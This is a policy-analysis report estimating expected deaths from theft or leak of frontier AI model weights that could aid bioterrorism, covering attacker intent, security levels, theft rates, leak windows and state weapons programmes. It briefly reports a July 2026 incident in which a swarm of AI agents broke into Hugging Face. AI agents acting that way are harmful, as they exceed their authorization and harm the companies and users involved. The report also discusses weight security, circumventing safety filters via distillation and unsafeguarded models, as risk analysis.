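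| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Deaths per year, experts | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

Multiplying 0.15 percent by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths, which differs from the estimate of 2,000 because the headline figures are medians of the simulated results, not averages.

The chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold between the first two columns. Multiplying the central values by hand gives a baseline chance of a lone attack somewhere in the world of about 0.9 percent a year. Most of that (0.6 percentage points) comes from biologists, a small group with the relevant skills. With AI help, the chance is about 6.9 percent, and most of it (4.4 points) comes from STEM graduates, a large group without those skills.

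Only part of this increase comes from the trial result. Righetti assumed that a model able to teach STEM graduates would also double the biologists' success rate and multiply everyone else's by ten. He also doubled intent among non-biologists because he expected more people to try once they heard it had become easier. If intent had stayed the same, the chance of an attack would have reached about 4.0 percent instead of 6.9 percent, so nearly half of the added risk comes from that assumption. He left operational success unchanged because he assumed that AI help with planning would raise it by about as much as the arrival of less able people would lower it.

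Besides the six experts, five superforecasters reviewed the estimate. Together, the eleven put the chance of an epidemic at 0.1 percent a year in the baseline and 0.6 percent with laboratory and planning help, and the deaths at 2,000 and 8,000 respectively. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and figures, which he acknowledges may have anchored their answers. Even so, some of their individual ranges did not overlap.

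For a theft, the increase in deaths matters more than the level, and the estimates agree much less on the increase. Righetti's estimate rises by 12,000 deaths a year, the eleven reviewers' by 6,000 and the six experts' by 2,000. Subtracting one median from another is a crude way to measure an increase, but the sixfold gap between Righetti and his expert reviewers suggests that the 12,000 figure is quite uncertain.

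### Intent

Righetti considers intent the most subjective of the six factors, and he expects further research to narrow it the least. Intent is the chance that a person with the means will, in a given year, spend at least a month trying to make a virus in order to cause mass death. Almost everyone he interviewed agreed that such people are exceptionally rare. Most terrorists care more about drawing attention to a cause than about killing as many people as possible, bombs are much easier, and an epidemic would also kill the attacker's own side. However, adherents of some apocalyptic and misanthropic ideologies welcome mass death, and a lone attacker has fewer allies whom an epidemic could kill. Several experts thought an attempt plausible about once in a generation.

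He tried to put a number on this in four ways:

- **Past attempts.** A review of known cases found about two STEM graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach. He converts this to about 0.01 per million people per year.
- **Other rare violence.** He regards murder-suicide by airline pilots (about one per 3 million pilots a year) and mass shootings (one per 12 million American adults) as at least ten times more common than epidemic terrorism. The closest match he found was plots to assassinate the US president, which he puts at about 0.1 per million.
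- **Beliefs.** He estimated that 450,000 Americans hold views that could justify an epidemic, and applied the rate at which violent extremists in better-documented movements act on theirs. This gives between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million, which he treats as a lower bound because it leaves out attackers with no ideology.
- **The survey.** Answers for STEM graduates ran from 0.01 to 100 per million. Some seemed to him unreasonably high, and he took the survey as an upper bound.

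His final value for STEM graduates is 0.03 per million, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. On a logarithmic scale, 0.03 is halfway between the figure from past attempts and the one from assassination plots.

The assassination figure looks like a mistake. Righetti divides 32 plots by 400 million person-years, but the 32 are all the listed plots since the Second World War, and 400 million person-years is less than two years of the American adult population. A rate of one plot per 400 million person-years, or about 0.0025 per million, would fit the record much better and is 40 times lower than the rate he used. A separate calculation in an appendix to the same report gives one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million. The main figure of 0.03 is above the top of the appendix's range.

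Multiplying the rates by the size of each group gives another way to test them. The baseline implies that two or three people worldwide begin a serious attempt each year. About 0.6 a year would be STEM graduates, or 18 over 30 years, but the case review found two. Most attempts would fail and many would leave no trace, so this does not refute the rates, but they are right only if nearly all attempts go unrecorded.

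Righetti gives reasons to think that many plots go unrecorded. Databases often miss those that the police foiled or the plotter abandoned, and American state and local authorities have no duty to report them. For ricin, a poison, public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. An undercount of that size, more than thirtyfold, would raise the appendix figure to the one in the main text.

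The past is also a poor guide because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and news coverage can inspire imitators. Covid-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent for al-Qaeda or the Islamic State, though it might have been expected to start such a wave.

Intent also depends on the other factors. A person who expects to need a year for a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than one who expects to need three months for a 20 percent chance. Righetti handles this by giving biologists a rate ten times higher than that of STEM graduates, but he does not formally link intent to ability. Four of his reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to extremism, and two argued the opposite. The superforecasters' range for STEM graduates was about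 three times higher than his.

The estimate for a theft changes in proportion to each of these factors, because they are multiplied together. If the appendix rate were right and intent were 30 times lower in all three groups, the added deaths would fall from 12,000 a year to 400, and the worked example's leak route would fall from 400 deaths per theft to about 13.

### What has to change for stolen weights

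Righetti's assumption of no safeguards can be kept when estimating the risk from stolen weights, and the trial he describes gives participants a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions. He expects that classifiers, restricted access and removing dangerous material from training data could lower the risk substantially, but only the last would still apply to a stolen copy.

Access is a bigger difference. All 220 million potential attackers in the chain can use the model, but a leaked copy would reach fewer of them. Scaling the result down in proportion would go too far, because people who look for a stolen model are not a random sample. Suppose the copy reaches 1 percent of potential attackers, but the people it reaches are ten times as likely as average to want an epidemic (both figures are invented). The added deaths would then fall from 12,000 to 1,200, rather than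 to the 120 that proportional scaling gives.

The baseline is also out of date. The control group in Righetti's trial has the internet and AI models of roughly 2023 quality, so the 12,000 measures the effect of replacing those models with a very capable one. A theft adds only the harm beyond what attackers could do with the other tools available at the time. If the best open-weight models trail the stolen one by four months, as Epoch AI's average suggests, they may already provide much of the help, in which case the theft would add only part of the 12,000, even on the day of the leak.

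His yearly rates also have to be lowered to fit the length of the window. In a four-month window, a novice who needs three months would have to start within the first month to finish in time.

Most of the steps in Righetti's estimate do not apply to a state that steals the weights. For example, the rate at which individuals plot assassinations is not evidence of whether a particular government wants a biological weapon. The estimate also leaves out proxy groups a state might supply, because Righetti puts groups of more than five people in separate categories and makes no estimate for them. An assessment he cites gives somewhat capable groups, with up to tens of relevant specialists, a 40 to 50 percent chance of success without further help. Even a perfect AI model could only slightly more than double that chance, compared with the elevenfold increase he estimates for STEM graduates. Any larger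 increase in risk from state theft would have to come from a government deciding to build or share a weapon because it has the AI model.

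## The probability of theft and how long a stolen copy matters

Righetti's chain starts at the point where capable AI help is available to anyone who wants it. Whether a theft would bring that about, and for how long, depends on four quantities:

- **Attempts:** the number of serious attempts per year to copy a frontier model's weights.
- **Success:** the probability that one such attempt gets the weights out.
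- **Spread:** the probability that the copy then reaches people the thief does not control.
- **Window:** the time until somebody else openly releases an equally capable model.

The number of thefts expected in a year, *t*, is the number of attempts that year multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds. Estimating the four quantities separately helps because different things change them. Better security lowers the probability of success and may discourage attempts, but it doesn't affect the window, which depends on how quickly the developers of open models catch up. The worked example used invented values for thefts (0.10 a year) and spread (0.10).

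### What RAND's scores measure

Anyone estimating the probability that a theft succeeds will probably start with RAND's 2024 report, which scores the feasibility of 38 kinds of attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of five grades of attacker. The scores draw on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Many gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a rough centre of opinion rather than an average.

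A score estimates the likelihood that a single operation can carry out one kind of attack. It is not a yearly probability of theft, partly because it doesn't account for how many operations attackers launch in a year. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, the weakest of five security levels. It counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remained. Both choices make a score higher than the chance of a complete theft from a well-defended company. The score also includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead, so multiplying it by a separate probability of an attempt counts some of that willingness twice.

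The scores do help in judging which attackers could get through which protections. Eight of the 38 kinds of attack are probably out of reach for amateurs, professionals working alone and criminal groups, but feasible for states. A company can therefore be fairly safe from criminals but still exposed to intelligence services.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gets closer to a rate by adding a probability and a period to each level. A company meets a level if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attacker of the matching grade who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Suppose such an attacker tries again every two months and the results are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then

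1 − 0.95⁶ = 26 percent in a year

and 46 percent in two years. Independence is doubtful, though: an obstacle common to all the attempts would lower these figures, and a foothold kept from an earlier attempt would raise them.

A stricter definition of "state-proof" security circulates among AI safety researchers. It requires that even one of China's highest-priority operations of the year would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. This means a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft per year, compared with 26 percent under Dean's definition, although both are meant to describe protection against the strongest attackers. These figures are targets, and nobody has measured any company against them. Some security practitioners doubt that anyone could protect a file in daily use against such an effort for two years.

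### How well developers protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), another account of the same story, places both companies below SL3.

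Newsit's Greek report *OpenAI και Anthropic* includes the companies' replies. Anthropic acknowledged that it has to invest more to counter advanced state threats, and said that protecting the strongest models was a matter of national security that required cooperation with government. OpenAI said that security was a priority and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI. In Newsit's account, neither company claimed a particular security level.

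Public commitments don't go much further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

Dean forecast in April 2025 that the leading American companies would stay at the second level until 2026 and then reach the third, which is close to what the Financial Times described. He also expected the move from the third level to the fifth to take about a year, even with a top-priority government effort. If he is right about that too, a state that tries to steal a frontier model in 2027 will face protection that was not designed to stop a state.

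The number of attempts is harder to estimate. Leading states probably have the capacity for many, since RAND believes that such a state can run more than 100 standard operations a year, and cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The number therefore depends more on whether states consider a frontier AI model important enough to target. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, argues that China has strong reasons to want American companies' unreleased models in particular, because they could strengthen its armed forces and speed up its own AI research. Neither motive involves biological weapons, so there could be many attempts even if no thief intends to make them.

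### Known thefts and leaks

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both can be true if a leak by someone with authorized access doesn't count as theft.

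Intruders and insiders have taken information other than model weights from AI companies. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of how the company designs its AI systems, and a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, describes what is probably the same Google case, in which an engineer left with more than 500 documents on chip design. These incidents are evidence that people get into such companies, but documents and messages are much smaller than terabytes of weights, so they are easier to remove unnoticed.

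The absence of confirmed thefts from 2023 to 2025 does not rule out a rate of up to about one theft a year, even if every theft becomes public. If thefts happen at random at a rate of *t* per year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3*t*), which falls below 5 percent only when *t* is greater than about one.

Many thefts would not become public. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups last for years before anyone discovers them. If only one theft in five came to light (an invented share), the absence of publicly known thefts would be compatible with up to five thefts a year. Dean assumes in his scenario that the American government would learn of a Chinese theft within a month. That would make the absence of known thefts more informative, but he offers no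 evidence for the assumption.

### Forecasts

Forecasting sites come closest to publishing a yearly probability. In Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...*, traders bet play money on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of its weights in a cyberattack before 2027. On 9 May 2026 the price implied a 41 percent chance. With about eight months left, that is roughly 55 percent a year. The true rate of theft would have to be higher, because the question leaves out thefts the company doesn't notice or announce.

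The price is weak evidence, however, because a single bet of 78 units of play money moved it from 43.3 to 39.6 percent. Some other markets are even weaker evidence. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...* had three traders and stood at 50 percent, about what one would expect if nobody had added any information. The Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...* covers any theft or leak before 2030. It had six forecasters in December 2024, and the 65 percent shown on its page may be only the slider's starting position.

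Narrower questions have drawn much lower forecasts. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the weights of Meta's OPT-175B would become public through a leak or hack by 2023, which did not happen. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. That September, in Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...*, 14 forecasters gave a 7 percent chance of confirmation that the agents had taken OpenAI weights.

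Dean ran an anonymous poll of security professionals at AI security workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He takes this as a sign that current protection against states is far too weak. In his scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most of their colleagues, so the poll may overstate the probability of theft.

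The evidence here doesn't justify a precise figure for *t*, but a defensible range runs from about 0.05 to above 0.5. The low end is the chance of theft that the stricter version of state-proof security would allow against a determined state. Nobody claims to have reached that standard, so *t* would be this low only if states rarely tried. The high end assumes that a state makes at least one serious attempt a year and that SL3 protection fails about half the time (an invented share). With the other inputs of the worked example unchanged, the result ranges from about 20 to more than 225 deaths a year.

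### Whether the copy spreads

The probability that a stolen model spreads depends mostly on who steals it. A state that steals a model for an advantage over its rivals has a reason to keep the model to itself, because it loses some of that advantage if everyone has a copy. A criminal may want to sell the model, and a disgruntled employee may want to publish it. A single average over all thefts doesn't show these differences.

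Suppose that states steal weights 0.08 times a year and 5 percent of their copies leak, while criminals and insiders steal them 0.02 times a year and 50 percent of their copies leak (all four numbers are invented). States then cause 0.004 leaks a year, and criminals and insiders cause 0.010. Security that stopped every criminal and insider but no state would prevent a fifth of the thefts and about 70 percent of the leaks. For a company just below SL3, the first improvements in security could therefore prevent many of the leaks while barely reducing theft by states.

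The worked example assumed that the copy spreads on the day of the theft. A later escape does less expected harm, because each month of the four-month window adds 100 expected deaths per theft. If the thief keeps the copy for three months before it escapes, only one month of the window remains, and expected deaths from the leak route fall from 400 to 100. If the copy escapes after the window closes, the leak route adds no expected deaths.

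A model's abilities can also spread without the file through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese companies could do this with a stolen American model and sell the results cheaply. If they published the smaller model's weights, as Chinese developers often do with their own models, the effect would resemble a leak even though the thief never shared the original. Distillation would use up part of the window, and the smaller model would probably be less capable than the original.

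*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, alleges that stolen American technology has already passed from one state to another. It claims that Iran attacked American forces in April 2026 with weapons that used Chinese AI built on such technology. "Stolen technology" covers much more than model weights, so the allegation doesn't show that a stolen model has ever passed between states.

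### How long the window stays open

Estimates of the window vary around Epoch AI's average of four months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the closed frontier and says the gap has been that size for several years. Other estimates compare the United States with China, which is a reasonable stand-in for comparing closed and open models as long as China's best models are open. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, putting the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, while Stanford's AI Index found it largely gone. An earlier estimate in the Cipher Brief column was seven to ten months.

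Anthropic argues that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped Chinese laboratories from evading export controls on chips and from distilling American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures. If it is right, though, policies that protect the American lead would also make each theft more harmful, because the stolen copy would stay ahead of open models for longer. At 100 deaths a month, a 24-month window would raise the deaths per theft from the leak route in the worked example from 400 to 2,400.

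That simple scaling may be too low. A novice who needs three months of work has one month in which to start if the window lasts four months and five months if it lasts eight, so doubling the window gives the novice five times as long to start.

General comparisons may also misjudge how far open-weight models trail the best models in biology. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, concedes that the model trails the best American models overall but claims it beats some of them in certain categories, such as rebuilding software projects. A model can catch up in programming without catching up in biology, especially if its developer left hazardous biology out of the training data. A stolen model would then offer dangerous biological help that open-weight models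 can't match for longer than the average gap suggests.

The date of the theft also matters, because Epoch AI's figure compares open models with closed models that companies have already released. If a thief takes a model three months before its planned release (a hypothetical figure), a four-month lag becomes a seven-month window before open models catch up.

For a state with its own AI industry, the comparison that matters is with the best model its own laboratories have, including unpublished ones. Those laboratories could catch up with the stolen model before open models do. But the state could also use the stolen model to improve its next one, and that benefit would continue after an open model caught up.

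### Other ways to get the same abilities

An attacker who fails to steal the weights may gain similar abilities by distilling the model through its public service. Anthropic names distillation as one of two reasons why Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind. Distillation replaces theft less fully in biology than in most subjects, because the developer's filters block many of the answers a distilled copy would need to learn from. RAND includes distillation among its 38 kinds of attack, so an estimator who uses RAND's definition of theft should expect more thefts and less harm per theft than one who counts only copied files.

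A state can also steal algorithmic insights, the methods that make training more effective, and use them to build its own model. Insights are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can convey one. They identify 44 kinds of attack and mainly recommend dividing up the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. They also propose five levels of protection modelled on RAND's levels for weights. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company practice, but the highest two could require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on remote work and travel.

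Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company could probably reproduce important secrets from memory. He assumes that 0.5 percent of them, or about five people, are leaking to the other side, a rate he bases on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. He says stealing insights takes about a million times less data than stealing weights, but his figures, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes, give a ratio of two billion.

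If a state has a 40 percent chance (an invented figure) of matching the stolen model within the window through distillation or stolen insights, the harm that the theft adds through the state route falls by up to 40 percent. The reduction is smaller if the substitute arrives late in the window, and for most proxy groups, which could not train their own model.

### From open release to a leak

A leaked copy has much in common with an open release. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the expected harm at around 100,000 deaths a year once open-weight models can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The baseline is a world in which no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards against biological misuse.

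Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a very large epidemic. Greenblatt estimates that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people and that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. That gives a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year, about a third of the total, so the rest must come from a much larger increase in that chance or from pandemics worse than Covid-19. He is unsure how many minimally competent bioterrorists there are, and thinks a few well-publicised incidents could inspire many more.

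A commenter on the essay calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population per year between 1900 and 2023. At today's population, that rate would mean about 2.4 million deaths a year, and Greenblatt's figure would add about 4 percent. The comparison shows the estimate's relative size but not whether it is right, because the historical average doesn't measure how many people would use AI to start an epidemic.

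Greenblatt's estimate is eight times Righetti's increase of 12,000 deaths a year. Part of the gap is because Righetti's 12,000 comes from medians. Multiplying his central values by hand gives about 30,000 added deaths, roughly a third of Greenblatt's figure. Greenblatt believes his estimate is similar to those of relevant experts, but he shows much less of his working than Righetti does.

To carry the estimate over to a leak, an estimator first has to shorten it to the window. With a 10 percent chance of spread and a window of a third of a year, as in the worked example, it gives

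0.10 × 1/3 × 100,000 ≈ 3,300 deaths per theft

where Righetti's figure gave 400. The total for both routes would rise from 45 deaths a year to about 340.

Like Righetti's figure, this one is too high to the extent that a leaked copy reaches fewer would-be attackers than an official release. On the other hand, a company that releases a model openly can first remove hazardous biology from its training data, which Greenblatt guesses might cut the resulting risk to a half or a third. A developer may not have done this for a model it never meant to release. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders would reduce the harm from either kind of model, and Greenblatt thinks it could eliminate most of the risk at this level of ability.

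The condition most likely to fail is that no comparable open model already exists. Greenblatt's threshold is close to Anthropic's CB-1, which Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed by April 2026. If open models trail by four to six months in biology, as they do in general ability, one would reach the same point between August and October 2026, or in February 2027 if the lag is ten months. From then on, a leak adds only the harm a stronger model enables beyond the open one. That harm could still be large, since Greenblatt expects deaths to keep rising as models make it easier for amateurs to succeed and eventually help develop new weapons.

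## What a thief would intend: building, passing on or releasing a weapon

Righetti and Greenblatt estimate what would happen once many people could use a capable model. A state that stole one and kept it would be a single actor, and the general formula has only two terms for its plans, *i* for setting out to make a weapon and *r* for releasing it. A government that decides to steal the model may later decide to use it for weapons work, to give the model or a weapon to a proxy, or to order a release. These are separate decisions that different officials can make years apart, and an estimator can infer little about the later ones from a high probability of theft.

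### What a theft reveals about weapons plans

Most of a state's reasons for stealing a frontier model have nothing to do with biology. Theft is evidence of weapons plans only to the extent that governments with such plans are likelier to steal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. With W for weapons plans and T for theft:

P(W given T) = P(W) × P(T given W) / P(T)

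Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of the governments able to steal a model have plans for a new biological weapon, and that 60 percent of those governments would steal it, compared with 50 percent of the others. After a theft, the probability that the thief has weapons plans is 2.4 percent, barely above the original 2 percent. If only 5 percent of the others would steal the model, the probability rises to about 20 percent. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because governments without weapons plans have many other reasons to want a frontier model.

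Raising *t*, the number of thefts per year, from 0.05 to 0.5 while leaving *i* alone multiplies the estimate for the state route by ten. But the extra thefts would come largely from governments that want the model for other purposes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 0.05 thefts a year come from governments with a 4 percent chance of weapons intent, and another 0.45 from governments with a 0.1 percent chance. The number of thefts rises tenfold, but the number that lead to a weapons attempt rises by less than a quarter.

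A government that steals a model for hacking still has it when a war or a new leader changes its plans, and the model may make a weapon look feasible to officials who had never considered one. The estimator therefore needs to consider the thief's intent over the whole window, not just on the day of the theft.

### What governments report about state programmes

The US State Department (2025) publishes a yearly assessment of how well other countries comply with arms-control treaties, including the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. The April 2025 edition covers events up to the end of 2024. Its findings on four countries vary widely in strength.

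The department assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, that it absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and that it can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. The department also finds that North Korea is violating the treaty. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the department describes a dedicated national programme there and says the country's capabilities date back to at least the 1960s.

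The finding on Iran is weaker. The department believes that Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes and could turn legitimate research into a weapons capability if its leaders demanded one. It doesn't know whether the leaders have ordered that this option be kept open. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the department described continued Chinese military research on biological agents and toxins with possible weapons uses, and that the effort involves AI.

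These are one government's conclusions, and much of the public evidence for them is indirect. For example, the department cites costly renovations in 2024 at a Russian military institute that once worked on weapons, and Russia's repeated declarations that it has nothing new to report. The renovations could be for either a weapons programme or a defensive one.

Russia makes similar accusations in return. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports the Russian Defence Ministry's claim that newly released American papers confirm military biological work in US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The papers included a map of laboratories that had studied dangerous pathogens, but public-health laboratories study them too. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* notes that Ukraine has denied the accusation,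 that the United Nations said in March 2022 it had no evidence that either country had violated treaties, and that the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an inquiry that November. True or not, such accusations can matter for intent, because a government that believes its rivals are arming has a reason to do the same.

If the American findings are right, the worked example's 0.02 for intent is far too low for some thieves. Russia or North Korea would have weapons intent close to 1, but they would also have had it without the theft, so the theft adds only what the model contributes to an existing programme. With intent at 1, an added chance of success of 0.01 and a 0.01 chance of release (the last two invented), the state route gives

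1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 2,500,000 = 50

deaths per theft, exactly the worked example's figure. Near-certain intent to have a weapon is compatible with a small expected harm, provided that the state is unlikely to release it.

China, which forecasters most often name as the likely thief, falls between these cases. The department's finding on China concerns research with possible military uses, which is much weaker than an assessment that it has an offensive programme. That wording doesn't determine a value of *i*, so an estimator might reasonably use a range that spans a factor of ten or more.

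### Holding a weapon without using it

States may keep a weapon they never expect to use in order to deter an attack, to be able to retaliate, or to avoid lacking something a rival has. *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond*, a review article, describes a scenario from a Washington think tank in which the damage from Covid-19 leads many countries to make biological weapons a significant part of their deterrence. A banned weapon is an awkward deterrent because its owner has to hide it from inspectors while making sure that enemies suspect it exists. Programmes also persist because institutes and careers depend on them.

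A government that wants to protect its own population may prefer a weapon that doesn't spread. Montague notes in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that weapons developers have often chosen such agents because they are easier to control. The take-off probability for such a weapon is close to zero, so the estimate needs a separate term for the people it kills directly.

History puts a loose upper limit on the rate of deliberate use. Since 1945 the United States had a biological weapons programme for about 24 years, the Soviet Union and then Russia for about 80 years (on the American assessment), and North Korea for perhaps 60. In these roughly 160 programme-years, none of the three is confirmed to have used its weapons in a major attack. If use happened at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing no such attack would be under 5 percent for any rate above about 2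 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, a weapon held for ten years would have an 18 percent chance of being used. The record is therefore consistent with both the worked example's 10 percent chance of release and a chance a hundred times lower.

The rate may also change. A government that is losing a war or about to fall may do what it refused to do for decades, and its behavior in peacetime provides very little evidence of how it would act then.

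### Release by accident

A weapon can also kill people without anybody deciding to use it. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. In 1994, an investigation led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

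The Soviet Union had joined the treaty four years before the accident. For a chain model, the case means that *r* is the sum of the chance of a deliberate release and the chance of an escape. Fear of retaliation lowers only the chance of a deliberate release. A state that builds a weapon purely for deterrence, and would never use it, still adds to expected harm because it keeps people working with dangerous material that could escape.

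One such accident in 160 programme-years is a rate of about 0.6 percent a year, or 6 percent over ten years. With only one event, the range is very wide, from about one in 6,000 to one in 29 per programme-year, and other accidents may have stayed secret. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so the deaths at Sverdlovsk were limited to dozens. The same failure at a laboratory working on a contagious agent could have started an epidemic, so the estimator has to consider what kind of weapon the model would help a state make.

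*A convergence of biological risks* (Axios, 2026) describes a heated debate among experts over how dangerous laboratories are, at a time when advances in biology are making a catastrophic mishap easier to imagine. New accidents may be hard to confirm for years, as Sverdlovsk was. In October, the American secretary of state said that he was following reports of plague escaping from a Russian laboratory and that Americans had no reason to panic (Nerozzi, 2026, *Rubio says reported Russian lab leak is a 'cause for focus'*). Such reports belong in a count of accidents only once someone has established what happened.

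The theft causes only some of this risk. Accidents at a programme that would have existed anyway count towards expected harm both with and without the theft, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The theft adds accidents if it leads a state to start a programme, expand one or switch to more dangerous work.

### Supplying a proxy

A state that fears retaliation could let somebody else carry out the attack. Governments have often armed violent groups, but there is no confirmed public case of one giving a group a biological or nuclear weapon. Libya shipped large quantities of guns and explosives to the Irish Republican Army in the 1980s, while it was developing chemical weapons, but it is not known to have sent the group any chemical weapons. Syria had a large chemical arsenal and supported Hezbollah for decades, but no public evidence confirms that it gave Hezbollah chemical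 weapons.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press explain this restraint in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). A state gains from using a proxy only if its role stays hidden. They examined a decade of terrorist incidents and found that investigators usually identified the perpetrators of deadly attacks, including 97 percent of the time when an attack killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Once the group is known, its sponsor is easy to identify, because few states sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understands this should be as reluctant to hand over a weapon as to use it.

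The argument is weaker when the weapon is biological. Nuclear material comes from a handful of countries, but many laboratories and natural sources hold dangerous microbes, so the list of suspects is much longer. An outbreak may not even look like an attack. When followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984, health officials at first blamed food handlers, and the truth came out only a year later, after Rajneesh accused his own aides. The FBI took about seven years to name a culprit for the 2001 anthrax letters, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. A leader might therefore expect to escape blame, and that expectation would weaken deterrence.

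Lieber and Press also assume a government that makes a considered decision. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Pakistan's government said he had acted without its approval. His customers were states, not terrorists, but the case shows that officials with access can pass on technology their government might prefer to keep.

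A state is more likely to supply a proxy with a stolen model than with a finished weapon, because the model has many other uses, both harmless and hostile. A state could share it with a militia for propaganda or hacking without making any decision about weapons, and the militia could later use it for biological weapons work. On the other hand, a state can keep the model on its own computers and give the proxy access, which lets the state monitor what the proxy does and cut it off. If the state hands over a copy instead, the proxy can pass the file on, and the model could leak further.

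Because a proxy may be much more willing than its sponsor to release a weapon, even a small chance of supply can outweigh the state's own plans. Suppose there is a 0.002 chance that the thief gives the model to a group with biological ambitions, a tenth of the worked example's figure for the state's own intent. The model adds 0.20 to the group's chance of success, and the group releases what it makes half the time. With these invented values and the same epidemic figures as before, the proxy adds

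0.002 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 2,500,000 = 100

expected deaths per theft, twice as many as the state's own use. An estimate that treats the state and its proxies as one actor, with one value for release, misses this.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple chain model to compare whether a biological event is more likely to come from the few, capable states or the many, mostly incapable individuals. The model assumes that actors' power follows a power law, meaning that the number of actors falls steeply and regularly as power increases. It also assumes that an actor's chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for the weak and close to one for the strong. The steps are independent, so an actor with chance *p* at every step gets through *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ.

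The tug-of-war between numbers and ability is easy to see with two classes of actor. Take 100,000 weak actors with a 10 percent chance at each step and 10 strong ones with a 90 percent chance (invented figures, like the others in this comparison). If all of them try, the expected successes are:

| Steps | Weak actors | Strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
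| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 |

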